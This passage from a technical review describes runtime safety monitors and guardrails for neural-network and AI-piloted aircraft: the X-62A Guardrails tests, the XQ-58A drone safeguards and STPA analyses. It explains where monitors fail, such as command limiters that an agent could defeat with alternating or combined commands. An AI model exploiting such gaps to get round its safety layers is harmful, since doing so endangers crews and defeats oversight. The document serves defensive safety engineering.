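The resemblance monitor was meant to help the system recover after it had slowed or stopped the aircraft. If the image then looked like the training data, there was at least some reason to let the network steer again.

*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes one way to measure resemblance, which its developers evaluated on airport images among other data. The method, called conformal anomaly detection, gives each image a score for how strange it is. One option is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and to use the reconstruction error as the score. Engineers also score a set of ordinary images that they kept out of training. The monitor compares each new image with this set:

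p = (1 + number of ordinary images at least as strange) / (1 + total number of ordinary images)

If only four of 1,000 ordinary images are as strange as the new one, p is about 0.005, so the new image is probably unlike the training data.

A single image is weak evidence, though. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever p fell below 1 per cent, a camera taking ten images a second would trigger about one false alarm every ten seconds on average, even on a familiar runway. The alarms would come in clusters, because successive images are similar. To avoid these false alarms, the monitor has to combine evidence from several images, which delays its response.

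A network may also handle an unfamiliar image well or fail on a familiar one, so an image's resemblance to the training data does not show that the network's output is correct. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists separate concerns about inputs that fall between the training examples, inputs that differ slightly from an example but produce a very different output, and inputs at the edge of the conditions the designers planned for. A resemblance monitor is best suited to the last of these, and the position monitors are still needed for the other two.

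### A collision-avoidance network with a backup planner

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained the second Boeing network to steer one aircraft around another in flight and then return to its route. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and trained the network on about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying.

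This network is much simpler than the one for taxiing. It takes eight numbers: the speeds and headings of the two aircraft, and the distance and direction to the other aircraft and to the goal. When Osipychev and colleagues connected its output directly to the flight controls, the aircraft's response was unreliable and oscillated. Instead, they ran the network inside a simple simulation to produce a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which an existing controller then flew. Calculating a route took less than 60 milliseconds.

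The simulated aircraft was deliberately less agile than the real one, a Cessna Caravan. It could turn at most 3 degrees a second, compared with 5 for the Caravan. At 75 metres per second, its tightest turn had a radius of about 1,430 metres, compared with 860 for the Caravan, so the Caravan should be able to fly any turn the network plans.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. In most of the failures the other aircraft had started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to work without a safety layer. The tests were also easier than real traffic, because there was only one other aircraft, which never reacted, and the network had perfect information about it.

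The team demonstrated the network on a Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, and Collins built the safety layer that flew with it. Cofer describes how the layer compares two plans, one from the network and one from a conventional backup planner:

1. It predicts the path of the other aircraft.
2. It predicts where its own aircraft would go under each plan.
3. It assesses whether each path would stay well clear of the other aircraft.
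4. It passes one of the plans to the aircraft.

Checking a whole route gives more warning than checking the latest movement of the controls, and engineers can view the route on a map. However, the layer can check only as far ahead as the plan extends, so one demonstration involved replanning to extend that period. The others included ordinary encounters from different directions, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the success rate, so the demonstrations support the design without showing how often it would fail.

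Neither planner can prevent a failure if the aircraft starts too close, which was the main cause of failure in Boeing's simulations. The safety layer helps when the current plan is bad and a better one exists.

Cofer, Osipychev and a colleague also analysed the network mathematically, with a program that can check every input within a range rather than a sample. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

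An analysis like this is practical with eight inputs, but each image in the taxiing system contains 216,000. Cofer thinks simple networks could eventually meet even the most demanding assurance level, but vision networks cannot yet. Runtime assurance is therefore most needed for the networks whose mistakes are hardest for a simple monitor to detect.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a flight test in this period. It describes tests of Guardrails, software that supervised a human pilot, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under experimental control software. The researchers completed 14 test scenarios with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe these flights were the first use of a control barrier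 function on a full-scale aeroplane.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows why they changed the method. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a filter that kept an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a boundary. The filter's mathematical guarantee put no limit on how hard the aircraft could manoeuvre, and it would no longer hold if engineers capped the commands.

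Guardrails deals with this by using a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly, a 180-degree turn at constant height. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 2,350 metres, takes 37 seconds and subjects the pilot to 2 g. The software keeps simulating this turn from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path measures how close the aircraft is to being unable to escape by this turn.

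Where Auto GCAS switches from the pilot to its escape manoeuvre, Guardrails mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is gone. The constant β sets how late and how abruptly λ rises. As a hypothetical example, suppose β is 1, the nose is slightly low near a height limit, the pilot pushes for 0.5 g, and the backup commands 1.5 g.

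| Margin | Weight on the backup (λ) | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.11 g |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.40 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 g |

Blending the pilot's command with the backup's does not always produce a sensible command. If one is a left turn and the other a right turn, an even blend sends the aircraft straight ahead, possibly into the boundary. The proof of safety does not require every blend to be good, because the pilot's share shrinks with the margin, and at the edge the aircraft follows only the backup, which by definition still works there. Blending also takes less computing than a filter that has to search for the safe command closest to the pilot's.

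The pilots deliberately attacked the limits:

- **Acceleration.** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard and asked for much more than 4 g. The software capped the command, and the measured load exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a g.
- **Height.** The aircraft started just below 21,000 feet, between a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700. The pilot tried to climb through one and then descend through the other. The aircraft stayed inside both, and λ always stayed below 1, so the pilot never lost control completely.
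- **Position.** The pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. The software banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot then tried to roll towards it, and the software, with λ close to 1, held the aircraft on its path.
- **Combinations.** In one test the pilot approached the boundary and the height floor together. In others the acceleration limits applied as well. After one attempt the pilot turned away, regained control, and then turned back hard towards the boundary with the nose dropping. The software blocked the turn and let the pilot pull up from the floor, but at no more than 4 g. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included several such attempts.

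Singletary and colleagues report complete success. The aircraft stayed within its height and position limits throughout, but it exceeded its acceleration limits, which would count as a failure under F3269 if those limits were predefined bounds. The overshoots happened because the software limited only the commanded load, and the aircraft's real response to commands was more complicated than the simple delay assumed in the model. Setting the software's limit below the true limit would prevent this, but would reduce manoeuvrability somewhat.

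The model also treated the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack and ignored the wind. The software did not control speed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

The researchers also found that the software began to intervene fairly far from the height floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more weight would reduce this, but they had decided to leave the pilot substantial control. A full takeover like Auto GCAS's avoids the bobbing but would be a poor way to fly along a boundary for several minutes.

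Fourteen successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in five. The flights also provide little evidence of how the software would handle a neural network. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to work with both AI and human pilots, and the X-62A can fly under AI control, but a human flew every test. A pilot trying to break a limit tests the software hard, but a faulty network could produce faster or stranger commands than any person would.

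### Learned agents in dogfights

AI agents (machine-learned programs that choose their own actions) had already flown the X-62A in practice dogfights in 2022 and 2023, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

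Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

The other was automatic. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, explain that the X-62A's simulation system confines experimental software to a small part of what the aircraft can do. If the aircraft leaves that region, a safety trip disconnects the software and restores normal F-16 handling, while the safety pilot still has some room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues class these trips as a form of runtime assurance.

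The Air Force does not appear to have published how often these trips activated, so the safety pilots' record does not rule out interventions by the trips. That record also covers only the dogfights, which may not have made up all of the 21 flights.

At the closest distances, the safety pilots could not have been enough protection on their own. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, about half the time an alert pilot needs to begin a recovery. Safety had to come mainly from keeping the aircraft on paths that would not meet, which depended on the software, the rules of the exercise and the other pilot's flying.

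### A drone with nobody on board

In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone, for the first time. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe its protection in more detail than anyone has published for the dogfights. The agents had learned in simulation to control the drone's roll rate, load factor and throttle. Several safeguards stood between them and an accident:

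- Command limiters clipped each command to a minimum and a maximum.
- If the drone exceeded its limits on speed or height, the flight computer disabled the agent. It then levelled the wings and the nose, held the speed steady and gave control to a remote pilot.
- The agent's own software also disabled it if the drone exceeded the limits.
- The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had orders to do so if the drone exceeded any of the test's abort limits.

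Bowers and Thomas examined these safeguards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen without anything breaking. For each command in the system, analysts look for situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent could do anything at any time.

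The command limiters checked each command separately, without taking earlier commands into account. If a limiter allowed a roll rate of 90 degrees a second, an agent could command full left and full right in alternate seconds, and the drone would rock violently although every command was within limits. An agent could also roll the drone most of the way onto its back and then command a pull of 4 g, which would take it towards the ground. The limiter would allow both commands, but together they could crash the drone. Guardrails can catch more of these cases because it simulates the aircraft's future path, although its simple model might still miss a fast oscillation.

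The second problem was that the team could not easily change the speed and height limits for disabling the agent, so they could only test the mechanism in flight by flying the drone into its real limits. On the F-16 in 1998 and again with Guardrails, testers had avoided this by placing an artificial floor high above the ground.

The third concerned the remote pilot's display, which did not directly show what the agent was doing. It could show that the drone was in autonomy mode when the agent was not in control. A pilot who does not know what is controlling the drone may intervene too late or wait for a correction that will not happen.

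Bowers and Thomas concluded that the safeguards were effective but would not prevent every likely problem. By then the design was fixed, so the testers had to address the remaining problems with extra procedures, which they considered heavy-handed. They recommended doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

### Failures that a working monitor can miss

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same method, before building anything, to a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. Training would encourage the network to fly safely. A filter would alter its commands to avoid a collision and keep the aircraft inside a boundary. The aircraft's safety trips would add another layer of protection, and a safety pilot on board would be the last.

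Several layers are better than one, but they can interfere with each other. On the aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues considered, a trip disconnects the network and its filter together. Suppose the network lets the aircraft drift too close to the leader, and the filter commands a hard turn away. If the turn crosses one of the trip's limits, the trip switches off the collision avoidance mid-turn. Both mechanisms have worked as designed, but the safety pilot suddenly has control of an aircraft still turning close to another. The filter therefore has to keep the aircraft within the trip's limits, with some margin. One purpose of the acceleration limit in the Guardrails tests was to avoid such trips.

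The conditions set for Have Leash also show which dangers the filter would not handle. The flights would take place by day in clear weather. The leader would fly a planned manoeuvre and deviate from it only by a known amount. A minimum height would prevent collisions with terrain, and the safety pilot would take over if an unrelated aircraft came near. These precautions are sensible for an experiment, but in ordinary service a leader may turn without warning, and a filter that tracks only the leader will not act to avoid a third aircraft.

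Bowers and Thomas give an example in which even the human layer fails. A drone, which they compare to the US Navy's X-47B, is coming in to land with little fuel. While it is still high up, it slips sideways. Its software treats this as a sign of a strong crosswind at the landing site and breaks off the landing. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and expects the drone to land, so does not order a forced landing. The drone may then run out of fuel, although no component has broken and the software has followed its instructions.

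A terrain monitor would not trigger, because the drone is climbing away from the ground. A fuel monitor might help, but only if it triggered while a landing was still possible and could override the crosswind rule. The designers would have to foresee that two reasonable rules could conflict.

### AI flights in 2025 and 2026

DARPA moved from the X-62A to standard F-16s in July 2026. The flights took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*. A kit on the F-16 connects an AI agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the pilot on board can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

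The switch lets the safety pilot intervene, but it does not limit the agent automatically. The aircraft's protections may still be active, since its core software is unchanged. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS can take over from the agent as it does from a pilot, and no count of interventions appears to be public.

The company Shield AI has flown its Hivemind software on more types of aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* lists the X-62A, the Lakota helicopter, the Navy's BQM-177 target drone and the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft. ASDNews (2026) describes a test in which Hivemind flew two BQM-177As at once. The drones defended assigned patrol positions alongside a virtual F-18 against simulated attackers. Simulating the attackers allowed the test to include complicated tactics without the risk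 of colliding with them, but also made it a weaker test of collision avoidance.

These flights show that learned and other advanced software can carry out demanding tasks. They provide little evidence about runtime assurance, because the public accounts focus on the missions rather than on how often a monitor had to act.

Shield AI is building a separate safety layer for Hivemind through a project called Resilient Shield (Shield AI, 2025). The project aims to meet the 2021 edition of F3269 with several monitors, much like NASA's EVAA. Shield AI's partner is Level 5 Autonomy Labs, led by Mark Skoog, who worked on the F-16 tests. Shield AI announced the work in December 2025 as research and development, and no flight results from the new layer are public yet.
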